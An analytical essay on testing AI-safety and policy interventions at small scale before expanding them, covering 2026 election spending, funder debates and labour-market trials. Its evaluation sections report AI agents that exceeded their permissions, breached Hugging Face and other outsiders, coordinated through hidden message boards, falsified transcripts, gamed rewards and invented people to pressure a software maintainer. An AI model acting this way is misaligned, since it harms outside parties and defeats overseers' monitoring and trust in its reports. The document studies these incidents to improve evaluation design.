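In November, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates that Leading the Future supported won (85%), as did ten of the 17 that Public First supported (59%). These rates show little about influence, because Leading the Future favoured safe seats. Its riskier choices often lost. The most prominent was Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. Political committees linked to the network spent more than $4 million supporting her. Two of Public First's winners, Wiener in California and Manny Rutinel in Colorado, had led work on state AI laws.

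Democrats won both houses of Congress, many after campaigning against the technology industry (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*). Safety advocates can't take much of the credit, because voters were also angry about data centres and worried about a series of cyberattacks that used AI. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centres.

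The new majority still can't pass most laws on its own. Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) counts 56 Democrats in the Senate, where most laws need 60 votes, and President Trump can veto what passes. Opponents therefore need to win over far fewer legislators to stop a law than advocates need to pass one. Leading the Future also plans to spend again in 2028, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

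The evidence is mixed on whether AI safety has become a partisan issue. In late 2025 polling cited by Gold, Republicans and Democrats were almost equally likely to be more concerned than excited about AI. In November 2026, more than two dozen House members from both parties formed a group on AI safety and innovation. But Lori Trahan, the Democrat who co-wrote the House bill on national AI rules, may go ahead with a revised version that her Republican co-author has not agreed to, and a law that only one party supports is easier for the other to repeal.

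### Bad impressions and the Flynn campaign

Reputational damage can occur without an organised opponent or a large campaign. For example, a legislator who has one bad meeting about AI risk can decline the next one.

In a 2022 online discussion of the Long-Term Future Fund's grants, a critic argued that funders overrated the danger of accidental harm from policy work. The critic said that a bad idea is unlikely to survive, because lobbyists, officials, journalists and politicians all try to influence a law, and that incompetent advocates would achieve too little to do much damage. The critic also said that funders almost never considered the risk of leaving policymakers' attention to somebody worse.

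A fund manager agreed that harmful policies and partisan conflict were very unlikely for most grants, and associated both risks with projects that are unusually successful at getting things done. The manager disagreed that bad impressions were just as unlikely, because people who want to meet policymakers often succeed, and the policymakers form an opinion of them even if nothing comes of the meeting. A small, unsuccessful pilot is therefore fairly unlikely to provoke organised opposition but can still damage reputations.

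The critic's main evidence on partisanship was Carrick Flynn's campaign for Congress in Oregon earlier that year. Flynn was associated with effective altruism, and two of the Democratic Party's largest donors supported him. The critic considered his campaign one of the riskiest things the movement had done, because it could have tied concern for the long-term future to one party. Flynn lost the Democratic primary, and the critic saw almost no sign that the cause had become partisan. The critic proposed, as a working hypothesis, that people worry a little less about this danger.

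Flynn's defeat in a single primary could justify only a very small change of mind about whether campaigns like his would make the cause partisan. He was competing against other Democrats, so Republicans had little reason to attack his ideas. As the critic acknowledged, many Republicans would have first encountered those ideas in the general election, as the views of a Democrat they were trying to beat. Suppose somebody thought there was a 20% chance that such campaigns would make the cause partisan, and that if so, a primary would reveal the problem one time in ten. A primary with no sign of trouble should lower their estimate only to about 18%. If a general election would reveal the problem seven times in ten, one with no sign of trouble should lower the estimate to 7%.

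The primary also ended too early to show every risk to the movement's reputation. That December, police arrested Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and one of Flynn's main backers, on fraud charges. His disgrace harmed effective altruism for reasons that had little to do with how Oregon voters had reacted to Flynn.

Money can create a similar problem for campaigns about AI. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a supporter's account of the bill, says that many opponents called the bill an attempt by big AI companies to shape regulation in their own favour, even though OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed it. Anthropic's donations to Public First Action make that accusation easier to repeat. A trial of the group's advertisements might show that they win votes, but not whether legislators have started to treat safety advocates as one company's allies.

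### Pilots that spoil later attempts

In another comment, a Long-Term Future Fund manager listed projects that could do active harm, including those with "poisoning the well" effects, where a badly run first attempt makes later attempts harder. The manager's example was a large programme to introduce high-school students to effective altruism. If it went badly, a later programme would struggle to win parents' trust.

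A pilot can itself cause political backlash that hurts later efforts. Suppose an experienced team plans to lobby a legislature in two years and has a 50% chance of winning a useful law. An inexperienced team could run a pilot now. If it goes well, the lessons and contacts raise the later team's chance to 60%. If it goes badly, legislators become wary and the chance falls to 20%. The pilot is worth running only if it has more than a 75% chance of going well.

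The figure depends on how far the bad impression spreads. If the inexperienced team meets only a few legislators, a failure might lower the later chance only from 50% to 48%. Assuming a success would be as informative as before, the pilot is then worth running if it has more than a 17% chance of going well. But legislators talk to one another, and a single newspaper story could make a small failure much more damaging.

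A botched attempt also makes later pilots harder to learn from. A medical researcher who gets an unclear result can usually repeat the trial with new patients. But a campaigner who returns to the same legislature meets people who remember the first attempt, so the second may fail because the idea is bad or only because the first team was rude. Likewise, a team may succeed partly because its predecessor was competent.

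Despite these concerns, the fund's managers did not think people should avoid risky projects. The manager who warned about poisoning the well did not expect most projects to be harmful, and thought the shortage of projects with a real chance of success was a much bigger constraint. Another manager encouraged applicants to try even projects that might make things worse, as long as they thought carefully about the risks, consulted the main organisations in their field and were willing to change course after criticism. That manager admitted making harmful mistakes and said that learning from them had improved later work. Taking calculated risks would not count against an application, but failing to take precautions would.

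Someone else in the discussion thought charities made the problem worse by expecting every new organisation to last. A large company can put together an imperfect team, close it if it fails and move the staff to other work. Founders of a small charity may lose their income if they close it, which gives them a reason to continue a project that is doing harm. The first manager suggested a financial safety net for people who do good work, so that they could afford to close their projects, but warned that it could create bad incentives.

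## Limited trials of AI safety evaluations and safeguards

An evaluation tests what an AI model can do or tends to do. In 2026, several evaluations reached people and companies outside the test, although evaluations look like one of the easiest safety interventions to pilot. Developers can start each test afresh, unlike a lobbyist whose mistakes legislators remember. They also run evaluations on their own machines, repeat them thousands of times and stop them when they like.

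### Two companies test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini), and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of the filters around its models, because the filters would have blocked the tests. The companies showed each other their results before publishing them in August.

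Anthropic mostly used one AI model to play users in invented situations and another to score the answers. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* that no model from either company was "egregiously misaligned". But GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with plainly harmful requests, such as requests for advice on planning a terrorist attack, and usually did so when simply asked directly. Every model except o3 also had some trouble with sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them too readily. In the worst conversations, models first advised a deluded user to seek help, then began to encourage the delusion after a few more messages.

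OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models were good at obeying a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. They were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to act against its safety training. In a test of factual accuracy, they declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more things up.

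The exercise clearly found faults, but it provides much less evidence that finding them made anyone safer. OpenAI describes Anthropic's results largely as confirmation of its own research priorities, though a few tests covered subjects it had studied less, such as whether a model would report wrongdoing to journalists. Both companies said their next models had improved, but much of the improvement would probably have happened anyway. OpenAI was already working hard on sycophancy, and it released GPT-5 in early August, only weeks after the tests. To learn what the exercise added, each company would have had to record which faults it first heard about from the other and what it changed as a result.

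The comparisons between models are also shaky. Anthropic ran most of its tests through a text-only system it had built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes in using tools in about 6% of conversations. The results also depended on the test. In the main set, o3 resisted misuse about as well as the best Claude model, but it did no better than the Claude 4 models when Anthropic let a different automated tester choose its own line of attack. Bowman and colleagues warn against reading the scores as precise rankings, and they regard some of the tests only as proof that a behaviour can occur.

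A bad result in an evaluation is more conclusive than a good one. A model that explains how to make a weapon has shown that it can, but a model that refuses might agree if asked differently. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes a successful test as a lower bound, because it establishes that a system can do at least that much. Anthropic and OpenAI's failure to find severe misalignment was therefore mildly reassuring about the six models they tested, but it is little evidence about later ones. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) avoided overselling the result by mentioning the "clear concerns" in the same sentence as the good news.

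The pilot exercise informed a decision about expansion. Anthropic expects such closely coordinated testing to stay a small part of its safety work, because it takes a lot of organising and requires expertise in unfamiliar models. It thinks publishing its test materials will reach more developers. OpenAI wanted more standard tools and saw a role for government institutes. Developers could train their models to pass published tests without making the models safer, a risk that the private exchange did not have.

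### Evaluations that harmed outsiders

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well several models could attack software, partly to decide what safeguards they would need before release. It ran them with fewer safeguards than its products have. Many of the agents (copies of the models, each working on its own task) tried to cheat. They gained access to the internet without permission and broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

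Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into a system belonging to a customer of another company, Modal Labs, and read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, stored on OpenAI's own network. OpenAI says its products and customers' data were unaffected. It locked away the unreleased model that had done most of the damage, delayed some training, and tightened its isolation and monitoring of models.

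OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the evaluation and meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation. METR accepted free use of OpenAI's models but no payment, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report. METR admits that it considered whether the report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some drafting choices, but it stands by its conclusions.

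Anthropic found similar problems in its own tests. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured cyber evaluations, the earliest in April. It halted its external cyber evaluations, which it later resumed, and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Axios reports that Meta has also said one or more of its models hacked real systems during testing.

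Whether these evaluations did net harm depends on what they are compared with. OpenAI calls the July attack a "warning shot", and the evaluation did expose dangerous behaviour in an unreleased model. A company that never ran such tests might discover the same behaviour only after customers were using the model. But a properly contained evaluation could have revealed most of it without affecting Hugging Face, so comparing the actual evaluation with no evaluation is too generous. Halting evaluations also has a drawback, because a company that continues to develop models without them will know less about each new one.

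### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI had evidence of trouble weeks earlier, some of it from training and some from evaluations.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff could see | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents were using an improvised message board, and some had forbidden internet access | One team noticed, but the leaders who handled the July problems did not learn how much it mattered |
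| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity | On-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity knocked out an internal service | Security staff made repairs, which also erased the message board, and evaluations resumed |
| 19 July | Another alert flagged unusual activity | OpenAI began stopping evaluation runs and connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

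The agents had a new message board by 8 July and began attacking Hugging Face on the 11th. The 27 June alert changed no decision, so it had no value as information. OpenAI has acknowledged that people in different parts of the company did not connect the signs. A rule to halt the evaluation after any unauthorised internet access, whatever the staff on duty thought of it, might have prevented the attack.

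The early signs did not show everything, though. Agents passing notes inside OpenAI's network is a problem, but a much less serious one than an attack on another company. METR found that the agents working together reached goals that none could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. More than 50 agents joined the main message board within hours of its first message. Part of the harm therefore appears only at scale. If about 3% of 20,000 agents took part in an attack, a trial of 100 agents would not necessarily have produced three attackers. It might have produced none, because there would have been far fewer agents to recruit or learn from.

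A small trial could also have missed the problem by using the wrong tasks. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the attack (some may have been impossible). These 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A team that drew ten tasks at random would have had a 92% chance of including at least one of them. But a team checking that its equipment worked would naturally have picked tasks that models were known to solve, and so would have included none of these.

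The amount of computing time also matters. OpenAI says that the agents mainly responsible for the attack used exceptionally large amounts of reasoning, and that some tried riskier strategies as they worked longer. A pilot that cut off each agent early to save money would have stopped many of them before that point.

When OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the unreleased model, it found that unauthorised communication and attempts to probe the test environment had become more common as the run went on. Some models had received rewards after cheating, which could have reinforced the habit. OpenAI found these trends with monitoring methods that it improved after the attack, so it is unclear how much it could have noticed at the time. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to be able to search training data for similar incidents and to test causes by retraining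 without parts of the data. This would help show whether a company could have seen the behaviour in a smaller model or a shorter run.

The records that monitors use may also be unreliable. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined. A pilot that relies on transcripts to certify good behaviour therefore needs some record that the agents can't alter.

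### The 122 runs at the AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident later the same month. It was comparing two simulated computer networks by asking agents based on seven models to attack them. In ten of the 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who had to approve it, but the volunteer refused. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

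Ten out of 122 is about 8%. If every run had an independent 8% chance of such an action, a trial of ten runs would miss the problem 43% of the time, and AISI would need 36 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The pooled figure hides large differences between the models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Chance that ten runs would show nothing | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
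|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven together | 122 | 10 (8%) | 43% | 36 |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 10% | 13 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 75% | 104 |
| The other five | 44 | 0 | unknown | unknown |

A ten-run trial would usually have revealed the problem in Mythos 5 but missed it in GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models may be more prone to this behaviour than their results suggest, because they averaged fewer than nine runs each. A model as prone to it as Mythos 5 would still have a 12% chance of not showing it in nine runs. The bound described earlier for zero observed harms is very loose at that sample size.

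The runs were not independent either. One agent left public messages offering to work with others and explaining how to use the accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. AISI says that most of the 19 unauthorised actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent. In the most extreme case, only one run in 122 would have started this on its own, and the rest would have followed its example. A fresh trial of ten runs would then have about an 8% chance of revealing anything, compared with 57% if the runs were independent. The true figure is probably somewhere between them. Later agents in a long series also have more to find, so the hundredth run takes place under different conditions from the tenth.

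Even a large trial reveals a problem only if someone looks for it. The unauthorised actions began on 25 July, and AISI noticed them on 28 July because a general security alarm picked up unusual traffic. AISI had no live monitoring specific to this evaluation. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert and found the other cases when they reviewed the records. If a ten-run trial had included one bad run, the testers might have looked at the scores and seen nothing wrong.

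There were earlier signs here as well. On 21 July, a week before the alarm, AISI had reported that models cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. In March it had introduced a test of whether agents could break out of their isolated environments. But the agents in this case did not break out. AISI had given them internet access to download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, to measure the most that the models could do. A trial that tested only for escapes would have passed them. The earlier evaluations had in effect been a pilot, but their good result no longer applied to the newer models. AISI says it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and was too slow to reconsider as the models improved.

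AISI now requires a specific reason before it allows internet access, and is adding live monitoring and checks that each task can be solved as intended. In some of the July runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to treat going beyond the task as the only way to succeed. That explains part of the behaviour, but some agents with correct instructions also went beyond the task. The 8% rate applies to these unusual conditions and does not estimate how often the models would act this way for ordinary customers.

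Making a live trial bigger also exposes more people to it. At AISI's pooled rate, the 36 runs needed for reliable detection would include about three with unauthorised actions against outsiders. Running the trial on a simulated internet avoids exposing outsiders. In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulation more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web gives the rates as 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At those rates, a ten-run trial would have a 3% chance of missing the behaviour in Astra and a 52% chance of missing it in Sol. A clean ten-run trial of Sol would not have predicted Astra's behaviour. However, a model that recognises a simulation may behave differently outside it.

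### When a safeguard works too well

So far the harm has come from evaluations that went wrong, but a safeguard could also do harm by succeeding. The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne argue that a system that grows more powerful before it fails will do more damage when it does. Safety measures allow that growth, so if some failure is coming eventually, they make it worse.

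Whether this holds depends on what people learn from small accidents. Suppose that a safeguard prevents an early accident that would do A units of damage, and that the later disaster would do B. Let q₁ be the chance of the disaster if the safeguard prevents the accident, and q₀ the chance if the accident happens and developers react to it. The expected damage is q₁B with the safeguard and A + q₀B without it, so the safeguard does net harm if

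q₁ − q₀ > A / B

If the accident does 1 unit of damage (A = 1) and the disaster does 100 (B = 100), a safeguard that prevents the accident does more harm than good when it raises the chance of disaster by more than one percentage point. For example, if the accident would have frightened developers into cutting that chance from 30% to 20%, the expected damage is 30 with the safeguard and 21 without it. A trial of the safeguard would correctly record the 1 unit of damage prevented, but not the increased chance of disaster.

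The events of 2026 give this argument some support. OpenAI's staff let the evaluation continue after the alert in June. The company slowed its training and delayed Astra only after the agents had attacked somebody else. Better isolation would have protected Hugging Face, but it might also have let OpenAI carry on for months with models that behaved the same way.

But other people did not learn quickly from the accident. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI admitted its part on the 21st. AISI's agents, which had open access to the internet, began their unauthorised actions on the 25th. Four days is very little time to redesign an evaluation, and AISI has made large changes since. Still, if the main benefit of an accident is supposed to be making everyone more careful, the first test was discouraging.

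Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne's argument is weakest against safeguards that keep working as systems grow, or that limit the damage when something fails. If a safeguard in the example above lowered the later chance of disaster to 10%, the expected damage would fall from 21 to 10. Some safeguards, such as monitoring, also make early failures easier to see instead of hiding them. AISI's alarm, for example, led staff to shut down every run within an hour. An evaluation can serve as a warning without an accident, if somebody acts on it. The argument is strongest against measures that remove the visible fault but leave its cause in place, and it is often hard to tell in advance which measures those are. In October 2026, for instance, AISI found that filtering the training data of openly released biological models was an effective safeguard but might not survive further training.

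Wei Dai, who has written about AI risk for many years, also worries that solving visible safety problems brings deployment forward and leaves less time to solve hidden ones. Company leaders and officials will hesitate to release a model with a problem they can see until somebody has solved it, but they will release a model despite problems they don't notice or understand.

Suppose that researchers need four years to solve a visible problem and three years to solve a hidden one, and that a company will release its system as soon as the visible problem is solved. It releases the system after four years, when both problems are solved. If a breakthrough solves the visible problem after one year, the company releases the system then, two years before anyone can fix the hidden problem. The breakthrough makes the company more willing to use the system but, unlike the race acceleration described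 earlier, does not make the system more capable.

Dai's argument depends on the visible problem delaying the release, and often it doesn't. All six models in the 2025 exercise were already public when the two companies tested them, despite their sycophancy and their compliance with some harmful requests. Fixing those faults would protect users and could hardly bring forward a release that had already happened. Astra is a better example for Dai, because OpenAI did delay it while reviewing its safety practices. Work on visible problems may also produce tools that expose hidden ones. Dai favours making hidden problems visible to decision-makers, and evaluations can do that when they test for new problems.

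A trial at one company can't show either effect. The company could test a safeguard on half of its users and count the failures in each half, but it makes only one decision about whether to build a more powerful model. Comparing two similar companies, one with the safeguard and one without, wouldn't solve this, because each would respond to the other's accidents. To test Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne's argument, researchers would have to follow both companies until a serious failure occurred, and by then the answer would come too late.

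To test Dai's argument, a company could at least record its planned release date before the trial and note whether a successful fix changed it. This would be useful evidence about the company's own plans, but it would not show whether rivals adopted the fix and released their systems sooner, or how many hidden problems those systems contained. The result also might not apply to other companies, because the same fix can do good at a company that would have released its model anyway and harm at one that would have waited.

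## Designing stages that reveal effects of scale earlier

Ordinary pilots miss harms that come from rivals' reactions or from a whole population taking part, but some designs can reveal a few of them before full expansion. In the earlier worked example, a pilot's gain before cost was 20 − 24s, where s is the scale-only share. A design that lowers s from 0.7 to 0.3 raises the gain from about 3 to about 13, so it is worth running even if it costs several units more than an ordinary pilot.

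### Job-placement help in 235 French labour markets

In 2007, the French government began paying private agencies to help young graduates find work. The scheme was for people under 30 who had at least a two-year degree and had generally been out of work for six months or more. Each participant got a dedicated caseworker and was supposed to meet them every week. An agency could earn up to €2,100 per person. It received a quarter of its fee when the person enrolled, 40% when they signed a contract for more than six months, and the rest if they still had work six months later.

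Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, tested whether job-seekers who got help took jobs from those who didn't. They sorted 235 local labour markets into 47 groups of five similar areas. Within each group, they randomly assigned each area a different share of eligible job-seekers to be offered help (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%), then randomly chose the individuals. The areas with no offers showed how job-seekers fared when they did not have to compete with anyone in the programme.

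Eight months later, the researchers compared how many people had a stable job, meaning a permanent contract or a fixed-term one of at least six months. Their main analysis covered 11,806 people who had not reported having a job at the start.

| Comparison | Difference in the share with a stable job |
|---|---|
| People offered help, compared with others in the same areas | +2.5 points |
| People not offered help, compared with people in areas with no offers | −2.1 points |
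| People offered help, compared with people in areas with no offers | +0.4 points |

An ordinary pilot would have drawn both groups from the same areas and reported the 2.5-point gain. J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised trials, says that without the comparison between markets this study would have found a positive short-run effect. As with the coached job-seekers earlier, losses among people not offered help made the help look more effective than it was. The pilot would also not have counted those losses against the programme.

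The programme could even have done net harm. By these estimates, in an area where 1,000 people were offered help and 1,000 were not, about four more people in the first group and 21 fewer in the second would have stable jobs than if nobody had been offered help. But the 0.4-point gain could easily be due to chance, and the 2.1-point loss is significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than usual. The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether the programme raised or lowered employment. Crépon and colleagues conclude that the programme created a negligible number of jobs for its cost. After 12 months, people offered help no longer had an advantage over their neighbours.

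The losses were largest where jobs were scarce. In the most competitive job markets, people who weren't offered help were 7.7 percentage points less likely to have stable work than similar people in areas where no one was offered it, according to J-PAL. The researchers explain this with a model in which firms can't expand quickly because they can't soon get more of something they need, such as managers or equipment. Helping some people search harder then mostly changes who gets the existing jobs. A trial in a prosperous town might therefore have missed the losses even with the right comparison group. The researchers also found clear losses among men but not among women, which they had not expected and could not fully explain.

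The experiment could not show whether the losses grew as agencies helped more people, although the model predicts that they should. Eligible graduates made up an average of only 19% of young job-seekers in the occupations they were looking for. Raising the share of eligible people offered help from 25% to 75% therefore raised the share of all young job-seekers offered help by only 9.5 percentage points, which was too little to produce a clear pattern. The researchers also had no usable data on people outside the scheme, such as less educated workers, who may have lost jobs too. A funder who can afford only a few areas would probably learn most by offering the intervention to everyone in some areas and no one in the others.

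### Estimating a market-wide effect from small changes

Comparing whole markets requires many markets. Wager and Xu give the example of a company with 200 million customers in 100 countries. If it assigns each country at random to one version of a product, its effective sample size is at most 100. They propose a method that works inside a single market.

Suppose a ride-hailing company wants to know how much more driving it would get by raising pay. A few drivers given a raise will work more, but if everyone gets one, more drivers will share the same passengers, so each will get fewer fares and the increase in driving will be smaller. Wager and Xu propose raising pay very slightly for a random half of the drivers and lowering it equally for the other half. Average pay stays the same, so the total amount of driving hardly changes. Comparing the two halves shows how an individual driver responds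 to pay while the rest of the market stays still. A model of the market then converts this response into the effect of changing everyone's pay.

A simplified version shows how the conversion works. Suppose that a driver works e% more when expected earnings rise by 1%, and that drivers share a fixed number of passengers equally. If everyone's pay rises by 1% and total driving rises by g%, each driver gets about g% fewer fares, so earnings rise by only (1 − g)%. That means g = e(1 − g), or

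g = e / (1 + e)

If e is 1, a pay rise for one driver increases that driver's work by 1%, but the same rise for every driver increases total driving by only 0.5%. If e is 3, the figures are 3% and 0.75%.

The method depends on four assumptions:

- The market has so many participants that no single one can noticeably change it.
- Participants affect one another only through a few totals that the company can measure, such as the total amount of driving.
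- The company has the right model of how those totals affect each participant.
- The change is small. To make a large change, the company has to move in small steps and measure again after each one.

Some AI safety interventions might come close to meeting these conditions. For example, an AI company might pay hundreds of thousands of users to report dangerous outputs, which its staff check. The users would affect one another mainly through the length of the review queue, so the company could vary the reward slightly and estimate the effect of raising it for everyone.

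The method does not suit race acceleration, because a handful of companies lead AI development, each is large enough to change the race by itself, and each watches particular rivals. Small changes also reveal only the effects near the intervention's present size, so they would give no warning of a backlash that begins above some threshold.

### Testing under the conditions of full scale

John List, one of the economists behind the model of scaling described earlier, wants researchers to look for problems of scale in the first trial. *Will It Scale?*, his 2024 article with Omar Al-Ubaydli in *Issues in Science and Technology*, describes the usual practice as comparing no intervention (option A) with an intervention under the best conditions (option B). List would add an option C, which tests the intervention under the conditions it would face at large scale.

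List used this approach at a preschool in Chicago. A normal trial of a new curriculum would have recruited outstanding teachers. His team hired the sort of teachers who usually apply to work in that district, to see how the curriculum worked with average teachers as well as excellent ones.

A trial that List helped run at Uber shows what can go wrong without an option C. In a small experiment in Seattle, riders who received a $5 coupon took enough extra rides to cover the cost of the discount. When Uber extended the offer to a larger group, it ran short of drivers, fares and waiting times rose, and total demand fell. Expansion reversed the effect on demand, whereas in the expansions described earlier a benefit only shrank or disappeared.

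*Making evidence scalable from the start can prevent policy 'voltage drops'*, an Australian National University summary of List's research, reports that between 50% and 90% of programmes lose some of their effect when they expand. That range covers any loss of effect, so it doesn't show how often expansion does harm.

A small trial can include ordinary teachers, but it can't reproduce a shortage of drivers. *Will It Scale?* therefore encourages governments to consider starting with a large experiment. It acknowledges that this costs more and could favour famous researchers at elite institutions. A large first trial also exposes more people to any harm the intervention might do.

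Covering all of a small market can limit that exposure, as Crépon and colleagues did in the areas where every eligible job-seeker got an offer. Uber could have sent the coupon to every rider in one small city, and a campaign could give one small state as much advertising per voter as it plans for the whole country. This would reveal harms that depend on the share of a market the intervention covers, but not those that depend on the intervention's total size.

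Researchers still have to guess which conditions matter. In the preschool, List's team had to think of teacher quality before testing it. In *Using AI to Generate Option C Scaling Ideas*, Fatchen, List and Pagnotta use AI to suggest conditions to test, with early education as their case study. That could help researchers identify more possible problems, but it can't show that they have found them all.

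### Agreeing on stopping rules beforehand

*Will It Scale?* drew a reply from two leaders of a Yale research group on scaling, one of whom had run No Lean Season's first pilot. In their letter, part of Issues in Science and Technology's *The Importance of Infrastructure for Scalable Policy Solutions*, they urge researchers to expand programmes in stages and design a new experiment for each. They warn that people find it hard to stop a programme once it has started unless they agreed beforehand when to stop. One reason is the sunk cost fallacy of treating money already spent as a reason to spend more.

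Suppose a campaign has spent $3 million, and its next stage would cost $1 million and do $500,000 worth of good. Stopping is better by $500,000, whatever the first $3 million achieved. But stopping may mean telling donors that their money was wasted and laying off staff. A stopping rule is easier to agree on before anybody's job or reputation depends on the campaign continuing.

A useful rule for stopping or scaling back a campaign specifies a measurement, a threshold, a date and the person who will decide, preferably somebody who does not work for the campaign. It also specifies whether the campaign will pause, shrink or close. With a vaguer rule, such as "stop if the campaign is doing harm", people will still have to argue later about whether it is doing harm and how to respond.

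More rules mean more false alarms. If a harmless campaign has five independent rules at each stage, and random variation has a 5% chance of triggering each rule, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23% in one stage and 54% over three. Most rules should therefore lead to a short review, with an automatic halt only for harms that would be hard to undo.

Publishing a stopping rule in advance can also help opponents. In the earlier example, a pilot campaign threatened an industry with an expected loss of $20 million, too little to justify a $50 million opposition effort. But if the campaign had promised to close once opponents spent $5 million, the industry could have eliminated the threat by spending that much. Campaigners could give such a rule to an outside reviewer before the stage begins and publish it only after the stage ends.

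### A staged plan for an invented campaign

Suppose campaigners want laws requiring independent safety audits before companies release their most powerful AI models. They work in a country where states can pass such laws themselves. The numbers in this plan are illustrative.

| Stage and size | What the campaigners measure | Stopping rule | What stays unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Three months: brief 60 of 120 willing legislators, chosen at random | Support for audits in both halves, by party; whether AI companies contact the legislators | Halt if support is at least 15 points lower among briefed legislators | Organised opposition, because no bill threatens anyone yet |
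| 2. Nine months: full campaign for a bill in four small states, with no campaign in four similar ones | Public support in all eight states, by party; opponents' lobbying and advertising nationwide; bills that would weaken existing rules | Halt if a bill to weaken existing rules passes a committee. Review if the gap between the parties grows at least 10 points more in the campaign states | Reactions that only a threat to the national market would provoke |
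| 3. Twelve months: audits in the states that passed the law, with no campaigns in new states | Faults that companies fix because of audits; cuts to companies' own testing; rivals' release dates, compared with plans recorded beforehand | Don't expand if companies cut more testing than the audits add, or if rivals bring releases forward because of the law | Whether the law changed the pace of AI development worldwide |
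| 4. National law | The same things, plus foreign companies' releases and foreign governments' rules | Campaign to amend or repeal the law if a review finds that it does net harm | How the worldwide race would have gone without the law; effects decades later |

The early stages can detect only large effects. With 60 legislators in each half, the difference in support has a standard error of about 9 points. The 15-point rule would halt a harmless campaign about 5% of the time but miss a true 15-point loss half the time. Stage 2 has only four pairs of states, so even if the campaign had no effect, the campaign state would do worse in every pair one time in 16.

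The first three stages take two years. If the stakes halve every year, only a quarter of the original stakes will remain by the end. The campaigners could save time by preparing each stage during the one before, but they would then have more staff and money committed when they decide whether to stop.

Campaigners can end the briefings and advertising campaigns of the first two stages, but they can't withdraw a law passed in stage 3. If stage 3 goes badly, they can only ask legislators to repeal the law, and by then there may be an audit industry that wants to keep it. Legislators could write an expiry date into the law, but the next legislature would still decide whether to renew it and in what form.

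### Options that other people control

People often defend small policy steps by saying that they keep options open. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin suggested developing policies both for centralizing control of AI and for dispersing it widely, then choosing between them when it was clearer which danger was greater. Holden Karnofsky replied that option value is "kind of a bad concept" in policy. A company or charity that keeps an option open will decide for itself how to use it. But campaigners who give a government a new option don't know who will be in power later or what those people will want, so giving it the option could turn out to have been harmful.

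An option's value can depend heavily on who decides when to use it. Suppose using a new power over AI companies would do 100 units of good in half of possible futures and 100 units of harm in the other half. If the campaigners could decide when to use it, they would do so only in the good futures, and the option would be worth 50. Suppose instead that governments decide, and that careful governments are less willing to use the power than reckless ones. If they use it in 40% of the good futures and 80% of the bad ones, the option is worth 20 − 40 = −20.

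Karnofsky's objection applies to things a pilot produces that other people could still use after the funder stops, such as a draft bill, a new agency or a published method for controlling AI. It doesn't apply to future spending, which funders still control, so a stopping rule for a grant has its usual value. But when calculating what a pilot is worth, a funder should not assume that stopping brings the remaining effect to zero.

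Refusing to create an option also carries risks, because a government without an audit law may respond to an accident with something hastier and worse. Karnofsky says that most actions that affect policy either centralise or decentralise power, which is one reason for his near-even odds. He also thinks that most work on AI affects policy, including alignment research, because policymakers will respond to how solvable the problem looks.

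### Only one worldwide race

The French researchers could compare areas with and without the programme because most job-seekers looked for work close to home. They acknowledge that if displacement had crossed the boundaries between areas, they would have underestimated it. Race acceleration does cross such boundaries, because a company that speeds up in response to one state's law releases the same model everywhere.

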